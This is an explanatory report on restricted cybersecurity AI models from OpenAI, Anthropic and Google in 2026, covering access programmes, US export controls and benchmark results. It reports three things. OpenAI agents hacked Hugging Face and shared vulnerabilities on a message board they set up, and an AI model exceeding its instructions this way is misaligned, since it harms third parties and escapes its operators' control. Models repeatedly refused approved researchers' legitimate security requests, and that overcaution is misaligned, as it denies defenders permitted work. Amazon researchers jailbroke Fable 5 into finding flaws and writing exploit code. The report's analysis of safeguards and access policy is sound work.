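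OpenAI had also trained this model for skill, with mixed results. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into exploits on ExploitGym, and at finding new flaws and judging their severity. It did worse than Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributed to shorter, less detailed reports. Sol also did better on a harder exploit test with the standard step limit, though doubling the limit narrowed the gap. A team that mostly finds and reports bugs could therefore have been better off with the general model.

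The strongest evidence of GPT-5.6-Cyber's skill came from V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. V8 saves time by skipping safety checks it calculates are unnecessary. It wrongly skipped one when converting a value to a whole number, so a missing value could turn into a very large number. A web page that used that number as a position in a list could read or overwrite memory far outside the list. The model found this flaw and a second one that let an attack escape V8's own memory sandbox, but not Chrome's main sandbox. Google confirmed and fixed the problem. OpenAI also counted three critical flaws in a popular database and more than 400 in an operating system kernel, but did not name either program.

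OpenAI was concerned about its own agents as well as misuse by customers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the company was still investigating how its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two OpenAI employees said the agents had set up a message board to share the vulnerabilities they found. OpenAI said GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved. Checking a user's identity doesn't stop an agent from exceeding its instructions, so OpenAI advised customers to run the models in isolated environments, specify which systems the models could access and review risky actions before they happened. It also required individual users to use hardware security keys from 1 September.

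### GPT-6 Cyber and the Linux exploits

In September, Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, had reached "Critical", the top level of cyber ability on OpenAI's scale. OpenAI had rated its earlier models "High". It restricted some of Astra's cyber abilities in the public version. On 5 November, it released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialized version that it also rated Critical. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find and validate exploitable flaws "while staying within the scope that researchers set".

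The day before, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* had described the largest test of its cyber model. A team of agents searched the Linux kernel for flaws, checked that they were real, tried to exploit them and wrote patches. One run produced working exploits for 948 flaws and cost $1.2 million, which Kovacs (2026), *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, calculates as roughly $1,280 each. Each exploit could give an ordinary user root privileges, meaning complete control of the machine, but an attacker would first need a way onto it.

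Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown. The other 360 were already known, though an exploit for a known flaw is still dangerous on machines whose owners haven't installed the fix. OpenAI's pipeline wrote a patch for every flaw, but Linux's maintainers may not have accepted them all.

GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited only 166 flaws with the same harness, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). The shared harness makes this comparison fairer than the one between Claude models in Firefox, but it still compares a specialized model with a general one. If the unnamed kernel in OpenAI's August announcement was Linux, GPT-5.6-Cyber had already found over 400 flaws of this type, and the improvement from one cyber model to the next was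 closer to twofold than fivefold. On ExploitGym, the score rose from 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber to 48.5% for its successor.

OpenAI's researchers also used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity. This is the better-supported result because someone outside OpenAI judged each flaw.

### What partners reported

OpenAI's own researchers produced nearly all of these numbers. Its partners have mostly offered praise. In May, Anthony Grieco of Cisco called frontier models "a powerful force multiplier for defenders", and Intel said it looked forward to working with OpenAI. Neither company reported a result from GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI said early testers had used the model to confirm serious vulnerabilities, and promised details later.

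The August account from SpecterOps, a company that carries out simulated attacks, was more specific. Jared Atkinson, its chief technology officer, said GPT-5.6-Cyber needed less than a day for a task that earlier models had failed to finish in weeks of occasional attempts. He also said it reasoned more accurately about what would stop a real exploit from working. His firsthand account is useful, but he did not say what the task was or how often the model failed.

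Palo Alto Networks has published the best partner figures, but they combine the results of GPT-5.5-Cyber with those of the Claude models the company also used, so they can't show how well GPT-5.5-Cyber did on its own. No OpenAI partner seems to have published anything as detailed as Cloudflare's or Mozilla's account of Mythos Preview.

Some of these partners also used the models to serve other organisations. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists 16 companies, including Accenture, IBM, KPMG, CrowdStrike and Fortinet, that could use the models in security products and services for their customers. The customers receive the findings, while the partner keeps control of the model. A town council that could never pass OpenAI's vetting for Daybreak Red could hire a firm that had passed, if it could afford to. In that announcement, the partners again described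 plans and gave no count of flaws found or fixed. DJ Sampath of Cisco, for instance, said the company was "exploring how to integrate these capabilities".

### Refused requests and refused applicants

The best-documented complaint came from security researchers OpenAI had already approved, who told the company that GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing legitimate requests. OpenAI's own test supports them, showing that the model would refuse about 43% of advanced requests from a user who had passed the company's strictest checks. GPT-5.6-Cyber fixed most of this problem for users with Daybreak Red. According to Axios, many defenders had similar trouble with other companies' models.

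OpenAI does not seem to have published how many people apply, how many it rejects or how long it takes to decide, and no rejected applicant appears to have given a detailed account. On its current help page, OpenAI warns that approval is not automatic and that buying its products does not guarantee access. It considers identity, risk, intended use and an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". This last criterion is far less objective than OpenAI promised in April, and it could easily favour well-known companies.

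The same page sets out what each tier can use:

| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Access |
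| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Separate approval |

OpenAI said on 5 November that it would extend GPT-6 Cyber to all Red customers over the following weeks. According to its help page, which already covers the GPT-6.2 models released later that month, customers still need separate approval and a check of their organisation's security setup. GPT-5.5-Cyber is open only to customers who already have it, and OpenAI will remove it from its API on 1 February 2027.

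Independent researchers have lost the most from these changes. In April, OpenAI included researchers in the first group for GPT-5.4-Cyber, and in August it still said Red was open to approved individuals. Now only businesses can apply for Red, although OpenAI says some individuals may have it as an exception. Shao reports that OpenAI was expanding early tests of Astra for defensive work to more individual researchers through Blue, but the help page lists no general reduction in refusals for them. Without an exception, an independent researcher can get a more permissive GPT-5.6 Sol but must use GPT-6.2 Astra with the same safeguards as the general public.

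## The US government order of June 2026 and the approved list of users

Anthropic and OpenAI picked their own users until June 2026, when the US government took over part of that decision. White House opposition had already slowed Glasswing's expansion. On 12 June the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Two weeks later it let more than 100 approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and OpenAI accepted a similar limit on GPT-5.6.

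### From a voluntary framework to a licence requirement

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June. According to S&P Global (2026), the order told agencies to set up a voluntary framework. Under it, developers could show the government a powerful model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. The agencies had until August to design the tests, so the process was not yet working in June.

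Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, for Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts led the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration.

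Accounts of the next few hours differ. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) describes several calls in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the bypass was narrow. A source familiar with the company told Fortune that Anthropic was given 90 minutes to pull the model and had received no earlier notice of a national security threat. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns.

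Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to get a licence before exporting "the Mythos or Fable models" to any country or providing them to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. His letter reached the company at 5:21pm on a Friday (News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026)).

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the department send a single company an "is-informed" letter telling it that it needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that the company's product will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China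 and Russia. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that such letters, unlike licence applications, do not need sign-off from other departments, and that this one had no interagency review.

The department was stretching both grounds. Anthropic's models stay on its servers, and customers use them over the internet. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the export bureau had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access. Mayer Brown also found no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. In a letter published by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026), members of the House asked whether the department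 had skipped the public notice that the 2018 law requires.

### Why a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export". A Canadian engineer working in Seattle was therefore treated the same as one in Toronto, as were Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic knew which companies its customers were but could not reliably check the nationality of each user. Because the order took effect immediately, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

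Anthropic seems to have had little choice that evening but to shut down Fable 5, a product for the general public. It is less clear that it had to shut down Mythos 5, since the small group of vetted partners could perhaps have sorted their staff by nationality within days. Reddie notes that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

Mythos Preview seems to have remained available. Lutnick's phrase "the Mythos or Fable models" could be read to include it, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) named only the two new models and promised that access to all others would not change. On 17 June, five days after the order, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had the older model. So Glasswing's partners probably lost only an upgrade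 they had had for three days and went back to the model they had used for their already published results.

### The hundred organisations in Annex A

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter saying that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an attachment, Annex A, to their foreign employees, or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), the list has more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies. A source told Reuters that many were Fortune 500 companies, in a report the South China Morning Post published as *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026).

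Little is public about how the government chose them. Anthropic described the group as US organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure", and Lutnick wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks", meaning the chance that the model would reach the wrong people. Fatimah (2026) wrote in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that it was unclear which companies were on the list. Neither the government nor Anthropic seems to have published the list since, or any selection criterion as definite as Anthropic's own test of whether an attack could affect 100 million people. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A company planning months of security work around Mythos 5 therefore could not be sure of keeping access to it.

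The original order was about foreigners, but Annex A made access to Mythos 5 depend on a user's employer instead of their nationality. A French engineer at an approved American bank could now use the model, while an American engineer at a company missing from the list could not.

The approved list excluded every foreign organisation, just after Anthropic had extended Glasswing to more than 15 countries. Semafor reports that European officials and other allies were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington. It also reports that the US had worried about partners too closely linked to China, apparently meaning a South Korean telecommunications company. Anthropic disputed that this was related to the order. Its spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations, according to Fortune.

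### Twenty customers for GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on the same day. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy had asked for the limit. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

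There was no export order this time, and OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, according to Fortune (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote only that it had shared its partners' participation with the government. But Sam Altman, its chief executive, told employees in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI would have found it hard to refuse while Anthropic's models were still switched off.

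A source told Axios that the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's tests partly support that description of Sol, the strongest of the three versions. On ExploitBench, a test of exploit-writing, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. But in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the parts needed for an attack but did not build a complete, working attack by itself.

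The reason fits the other two versions less well. OpenAI described Terra as performing about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, and Luna as its cheapest model, yet both faced the same limit. All three versions improved on an exploit-writing benchmark when given more time to reason, so Terra and Luna weren't harmless. Still, officials with a settled set of tests might have approved those two for release on the first day.

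OpenAI accepted the limit as a short-term step but objected to making it "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from defenders and others. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company had expected that it might have to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer.

### How the two restrictions ended

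The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, after 18 days. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that Lutnick based his third letter on Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the models, and work with the government on how to release current and future models. Fable 5 became available again to users worldwide on 1 July.

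Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, which Anthropic had trained while working with the government. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. This is still a small inconvenience for users, because blocked requests go to an older model.

Mythos 5 returned more slowly. The approved list had lost its legal force, but as of 30 June Anthropic had restored the model only to the American organisations approved on 26 June, and it was still "coordinating" with the government over Glasswing's other US and foreign members. In July, Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) described international partners as still waiting. On 25 August, ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026)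 reported broader access through security companies' products and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program.

OpenAI's limit lasted 13 days. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran further tests, and the government cleared a broad launch on 7 July, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). OpenAI widened the preview globally and opened all three versions to the public on 9 July (Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*).

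The government kept its leverage over developers. At the July hearing, a congressman asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary framework. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". On 3 August, five senators complained in a letter (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) that the restrictions were opaque and unpredictable. They asked for the standards and legal authority behind the restrictions and for a way for companies to appeal. They also argued that customers who can't predict whether they will keep access to an American model may choose a Chinese one.

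### Foreign spies or locked-out defenders

Lutnick said the reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)). The concern was sensible. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 was the same model behind a set of filters, so if the filters failed, anyone with an account could have used those abilities.

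The Amazon finding is poor evidence that they had failed. Anthropic tried the same tasks on weaker models, and several, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one exploit demonstration, so a Chinese intelligence officer would have gained nothing from this particular jailbreak. Anthropic ran these tests itself and badly wanted its product back, but it named the models, and Amazon and the government both had the report and could check the results.

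The government could reply that one bypass suggests others exist, and that it couldn't wait for a worse one. Kessler insisted that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models and pointed to CAISI's role. But the government has not published the assessment behind the order, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

Part of the problem was the lack of an agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before a government should act. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first two criteria but might score higher on ease of discovery, because Anthropic described it as little more than asking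 the model to read some code and fix the flaws.

The jailbreak also had little to do with Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and relied instead on Anthropic's choice of partners. An approved list at least addresses the risk in that choice, and would have been a more proportionate first step than a worldwide licence requirement. The department adopted such a list two weeks later.

More than 100 security researchers publicly objected that the ban was hampering legitimate defensive work. According to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, they argued that access limits put defenders at a disadvantage. They were right, since attackers keep working while defenders wait for a licence, but the size of the harm is harder to judge. The shutdown was short, Mythos Preview seems to have remained available, and no organisation appears to have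 tied a particular break-in to the missing models.

In the senators' more concrete example, OpenAI's models broke into another company's network in July (apparently the Hugging Face incident), and the victim used a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused too many of its requests. A government list would not have caused those refusals, but tighter filters like those Anthropic added to Fable 5 make them more likely.

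### Government agencies as users and testers

On 10 June, while officials were deciding which companies could have these models, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* that technology leaders at many agencies had no clear direction from the White House on obtaining Mythos or using it on their networks. CISA got full access to Mythos Preview around that time, two months after Glasswing's launch partners, but a week later it still had no clear guidance.

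Anthropic had briefed CISA before the April launch, so the agency knew about the model long before it could fully use it. The delay supports IAPS's point that federal agencies should have been more involved, but it also complicates the case for having the government run the list. Google later gave governments priority for its own restricted cyber model.

Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, lost some of its early access. It tested Mythos Preview in April and helped look for weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards before June. But it did not receive Mythos 5.1 for testing before Anthropic released the model to approved partners on 1 September, although similar American bodies did. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, writes that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its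 pre-release tests, and that it raised fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers.

The June controls had ended two months before the decision, so they can't explain it by themselves. The decision deprived outsiders of a useful check, because the institute's April tests were among the few public measurements of Mythos Preview that did not come from Anthropic or a partner.

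## Google's Gemini cyber models and the Fairwind Program, from July 2026

Google announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber on 21 July 2026, the day it opened CodeMender to customers. Google fine-tuned this small model to find, confirm and patch vulnerabilities, whereas the earlier Sec-Gemini was mostly a general model with better data to look up. The new model seems to be the first security system that Google openly restricted for fear of misuse.

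### Many cheap runs instead of one expensive one

Flash is Google's line of small, fast models. To train the cyber version, Google picked out good examples of real flaws using its OSV database, which covers more than 700,000 open-source vulnerabilities, and over ten years of OSS-Fuzz results. The model also learned to use standard security tools and to work for hours on very large programs.

CodeMender calls the model several times on the same code. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber*, multiple agents work together to produce one report. Popa and Flynn argue that a large program has far too many possible paths for one call to a big, expensive model to explore.

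Running a cheap model several times can be more likely to find a flaw than running a larger model once. Suppose the cheap model has a 30% chance of finding a particular flaw in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that five runs all miss it is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the chance that at least one finds it is about 83%. A single run of a larger model might have only a 70% chance.

Assuming that runs are independent is optimistic, because copies of the same model tend to fail for the same reasons. Suppose the cheap model finds half of a program's flaws 60% of the time and never finds the other half, because it can't recognize that kind of mistake. One run still finds 30% of the flaws on average, but five runs find only about 49%, and no number of runs can find more than 50%. Popa and Flynn acknowledge that basic models can get stuck finding the same issue repeatedly, but they report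 that 3.5 Flash Cyber kept finding new vulnerabilities as they added runs.

Google charged $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens for Gemini 3.6 Flash, an ordinary model it released the same day. Mythos Preview cost $25 and $125. At those prices, five Flash runs would cost 30% as much as one Mythos Preview run of the same length.

The extra runs create extra work, though. If a program has 10 flaws, and a model finds three of them and raises four false alarms in each run, five runs would produce 15 correct reports covering only about eight different flaws. They would also produce 20 false alarms if none were repeated. After merging duplicates, the share of findings that are real would fall from 43% with one run to 29% with five.

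Merging duplicates takes fairly little work, but to rule out a false alarm the agent may have to build the program and attack it. Trusting only findings that appear in several runs would save time, but it would also discard the rare ones that make repeated runs worthwhile. Each real flaw also needs a patch, a test and human approval. Google Cloud's advice on scanning at this scale includes budgeting hardware and tokens for fixes, builds and tests as well as for finding flaws, and managing the demands on engineers' time.

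### The CyberGym and V8 results

Popa and Flynn describe CodeMender with 3.5 Flash Cyber as competitive with much larger models on CyberGym. They let the agent call the model up to five times before it gave a final report, and they took rivals' scores from the rivals' own publications. A later copy of their post labels the chart "pass@1", which normally means success at the first attempt. The label is defensible because the agent submitted one report, but readers could easily think the model had run only once.

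CyberGym also suits repeated runs unusually well, because a crash shows which attempt worked. Different developers' scores are hard to compare. According to Tech Jack Solutions' guide to the benchmark, Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on all 1,507 tasks with one attempt each, while the benchmark's original paper reported results on 300.

Google's test on Chrome's V8 engine is more informative because the models had to search a very complicated real program. With the same number of runs for each model, 3.5 Flash Cyber found 55 different confirmed issues, ordinary 3.5 Flash found 47 and Claude Opus 4.6 found 36. Of the 55 issues, 10 were found only by 3.5 Flash Cyber.

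So the other two had found 45 of Flash Cyber's issues between them. Since ordinary Flash found 47, it must have found at least two that Flash Cyber missed. Fine-tuning raised the number of issues found by 17%, which is useful but not a fundamental change in ability.

The lead over Opus 4.6 was bigger, at 53%, but Opus 4.6 was more than five months old by then. In a related test on proposed changes to Chrome's code, Popa and Flynn left out newer rival models because their safeguards made them refuse the tasks. Google, as a Glasswing partner, could use Mythos Preview, but the V8 comparison does not include it. Google also did not report how many false findings its staff dismissed to arrive at the 55.

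The best argument for restricting the model is what Google's own cloud security researchers found. In two hours, the model found flaws in public interfaces that would let an attacker run code on Google's systems, and a memory flaw in a sensitive service. It then wrote an exploit that worked every time despite two standard defences, one that shuffles memory addresses and one that stops a program from running code in memory it can also write to.

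### A pilot for unnamed governments

Popa and Flynn offered 3.5 Flash Cyber only to governments and trusted partners, in a limited pilot through CodeMender. They cited "the dual-use nature of this technology" and wanted to give defenders a head start while reducing the risk of misuse.

It is much harder to judge whether Google chose the right defenders, because it published no selection criteria and named no governments. The pilot was to begin "soon", and Google replaced the model six weeks later, so the pilot's members can't have had long to use it. Constantin (2026) notes in *Google releases Gemini 3.8 Flash and a cybersecurity variant limited to governments* that the governments with access to the replacement were also unnamed.

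### Who is in the Fairwind Program

Google released the replacement, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, on 2 September together with a larger access scheme, the Fairwind Program. Four Flynn, Google's vice president for security and privacy, named three groups that would get access first: governments and national cyber authorities, operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and power companies, and technology platforms whose software millions of people depend on (Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*).

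Flynn counted more than 650 partners at the launch, over three times as many as Glasswing had after its June expansion. However, Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* says that only "a set of" the partners get the restricted cyber models, which they can also use inside CodeMender. Google does not seem to have said how many partners get the models, or exactly what the others receive. The 650 figure therefore can't be compared directly with Glasswing's 200 partners, all of whom were admitted to use Mythos Preview.

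Google checks an applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. A partner may give the cyber models only to its internal security, incident response or penetration testing teams. It must track what those employees do, and they must log in with a phishing-resistant method. They may simulate authorised attacks, reverse-engineer programs and analyse malware, but only for defence or academic research.

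Partners also cannot share or sell access to the models, whereas OpenAI lets approved security firms build its restricted models into services for their customers. Google's rule limits the number of users, but it makes it harder for a small hospital to benefit from the models by hiring an approved firm.

KIberblick's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) reports that Google offers zero data retention to partners who use a model directly. This protects details of the partners' unfixed flaws but makes misuse harder to notice, as OpenAI had warned about its own cyber model.

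Most of these rules are what one would expect from a company worried about misuse, but the application process looks more commercial. Applicants contact their Google Cloud account team, and Google sends those who are not yet customers to a page about becoming one. Google says it will reply to eligible partners who "meet our criteria". Its public description gives priority groups and conditions of use but no threshold like Anthropic's 100 million people, so a rejected water company would not know whether Google doubted its security, considered it too small or had a long queue.

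Foreign governments have a further reason to hesitate, because the June order showed that Washington could cut off foreign users of an American model overnight. A government that had reorganised its security work around Fairwind would have little protection against that. *Google bawi się w Departament Stanu* (2026), an opinion column in iMagazine, argues that countries are handing a technology company the keys to state infrastructure because they have no alternative. This exaggerates Google's control, since developers must still approve CodeMender's patches.

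### Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber

The new model scored 86.2% on CyberGym, according to SC Media's *Google launches Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber*. OpenAI's updated GPT-5.5-Cyber had scored 85.6% in June. If both companies ran the full benchmark, the gap is about nine tasks out of 1,507, which is too small to show which model is better at finding flaws.

CyberGym covers mainly C and C++, so Google built an internal test with complicated programs in 20 languages. The model succeeded on more than 70% of the tasks. The test is private, so outsiders can't tell how hard it is.

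Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* states that the company prioritized fixing flaws over offensive skills such as exploitation. On CWE-Bench, a patching test run by the outside company Collinear, the model's first patch was correct 47.2% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a leading larger model that cost considerably more. That is a good result for a small model, but the first patch was still wrong more than half the time, which does not fit well with Flynn's promise of "verified, deployment-ready patches in minutes". CodeMender's own checks should catch some of the bad patches, and CWE-Bench is meant to be difficult, but a customer would be unwise to approve patches without reading them.

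Google also reported results from its own teams:

- Chrome's security team found that the model produced "2.6 times more correct patches" than the best commercial models.
- Wiz, a cloud security company that Google owns, measured recall 7.5 to 9.7% higher than other leading models on its internal penetration-testing benchmark, at between a half and a fifth of the cost.
- Google's cloud researchers found a critical flaw in less than two hours, when such research usually takes months.

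Google did not name the other models or give the number of patches, which makes the Chrome figure less informative. Google had already complained in July that newer rival models refused security tasks. If some of the models in the Chrome comparison also refused, the 2.6 figure partly reflects their safeguards rather than their skill.

### The Gemini 4 versions

By November, Google Cloud's documentation listed two additional restricted models for Fairwind customers, Gemini 4 Argon Cyber Permissive and Gemini 4 Carbon for cyber, whose technical name also contains "cyber-permissive". The names suggest that Google mainly reduced the models' refusals. It does not seem to have published separate scores that would show whether it also made them more skilled.

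The ordinary versions of both models are general-purpose. Google released Argon to everyone on 13 October. It announced Carbon on 28 October but gave it first to selected defenders, with wider access through Fairwind to follow. KIberblick reports that Google wanted to adjust its safeguards before a broad release and was taking part in the US government's voluntary tests of new models. Google released Carbon to developers, businesses and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

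Google DeepMind published these scores for Carbon and its rivals:

| Model | ExploitGym (building exploits) | SEC-bench Pro (finding flaws) | CWE-bench (patching) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.8% | 88.2% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 42.0% | 83.4% | 68.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | 85.4% | 68.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34.5% | Not given | 67.0% |

Carbon's biggest lead is in building exploits, a skill Google said in September it had made a lower priority. Carbon's ExploitGym score is higher than the 48.5% that OpenAI reported a week later for its restricted GPT-6 Cyber, although the two companies may have tested under different conditions. Google measured Carbon's security scores without the safeguards it adds to the public product, so they are a better guide to what an approved defender can do with the permissive version than to what a member of the public can do.

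Carbon also weakens Google's argument for small models. Its introductory price was $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, compared with $0.75 and $3.75 for ordinary Gemini 3.8 Flash. Five Flash runs would cost almost twice as much as one Carbon run of the same length, and Google says 3.8 Flash sometimes uses more tokens on hard tasks. Small models may still be faster, and two or three runs may be enough, but the price gap within Google's own range is far smaller than the gap with Mythos Preview.

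Kovacs (2026), in *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code*, reports an unusual defensive use of Carbon, one of the first to be published. Google DeepMind used agents built on the model to prove security guarantees for libsignal, the code library behind the messaging app Signal. Such a proof can rule out a whole class of flaws, but only for the properties that somebody thought to state.

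### What the partners have reported

SiliconANGLE names Snowflake, CrowdStrike and Datadog among Fairwind's participants, and ThreatCluster adds Palo Alto Networks. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were also launch partners in Glasswing and had signed up to OpenAI's programme. This overlap helps their customers, but it also means that the programmes reach fewer separate defenders than their partner counts, 650 in one and 200 in another, suggest.

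Google published endorsements from partners when it launched Fairwind, but no independent partner appears to have since published a detailed account of how many flaws the cyber models found, how many reports were false or how many patches its developers accepted. The measurements Google highlighted came from Chrome, Wiz and its own cloud researchers. The early testers it cited in July were also from Wiz and Google Cloud.

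Wiz has made one concrete discovery. KIberblick reports that the company used Argon to find the php2shell flaws in the programming language PHP on 19 August, nearly two months before Google released the model. This is good evidence that early access can produce real findings. But Google owns Wiz, so the discovery doesn't show whether an outside hospital or telephone company would benefit similarly from Fairwind.

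### Selling the agent without the cyber model

Any Google Cloud customer can use CodeMender with public models, but Google reserves the cyber models for approved defenders. The V8 test suggests that ordinary customers lose fairly little when they are only looking for flaws. Google says the two versions of Gemini 3.8 share the same core, which cybersecurity training helped improve.

Google is therefore mostly withholding permission for tasks like writing exploits. This restriction is sensible because nearly every organisation needs to find its own flaws, and far fewer need working attacks. But according to Google's documentation, CodeMender's verification step works best with a cyber model. So a small company without Fairwind access may get nearly as many findings as a bank with access, but less help identifying the false ones, even though it has fewer people to check them.

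If Google is right that many runs of a small, cheap model can compete with one run of a large one, restricting access to its models also has a limited effect, because an attacker can try the same approach with a downloadable model that has no safeguards. The attacker would have to build a harness and would lack Google's fine-tuning, but could tolerate false alarms much better than a defender, since one working exploit may be enough.

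Google could reduce the disadvantage for ordinary customers by letting CodeMender run a cyber model for them without giving them direct control of it, much as Anthropic's Claude Security does with Mythos. But CodeMender runs its exploits on the customer's machine, where the customer could copy them. Google could instead run the exploits on its own servers and return only the verdict and the patch. Customers would then have to send Google enough of their code to build the program, and many of them chose CodeMender to avoid doing that.

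## How long the selected partners' head start lasted

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview so that defenders could fix important software before attackers had a similar model. That head start lasted about five months, from the announcement on 7 April 2026 until people could download a broadly comparable model with weak safeguards. Many launch partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement, so their head start was slightly longer.

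| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| 30 April | UK tests put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 level with Mythos Preview | 23 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards | 63 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns after the US export controls | 85 |
| About 28 August | Z.ai's planned date for publishing GLM-5.3's weights | 143 |
| 6 October | Anthropic replaces Glasswing's invited list with three tiers for applicants | 182 |
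| 4 November | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 211 |

### A rival in three weeks, a public version in nine

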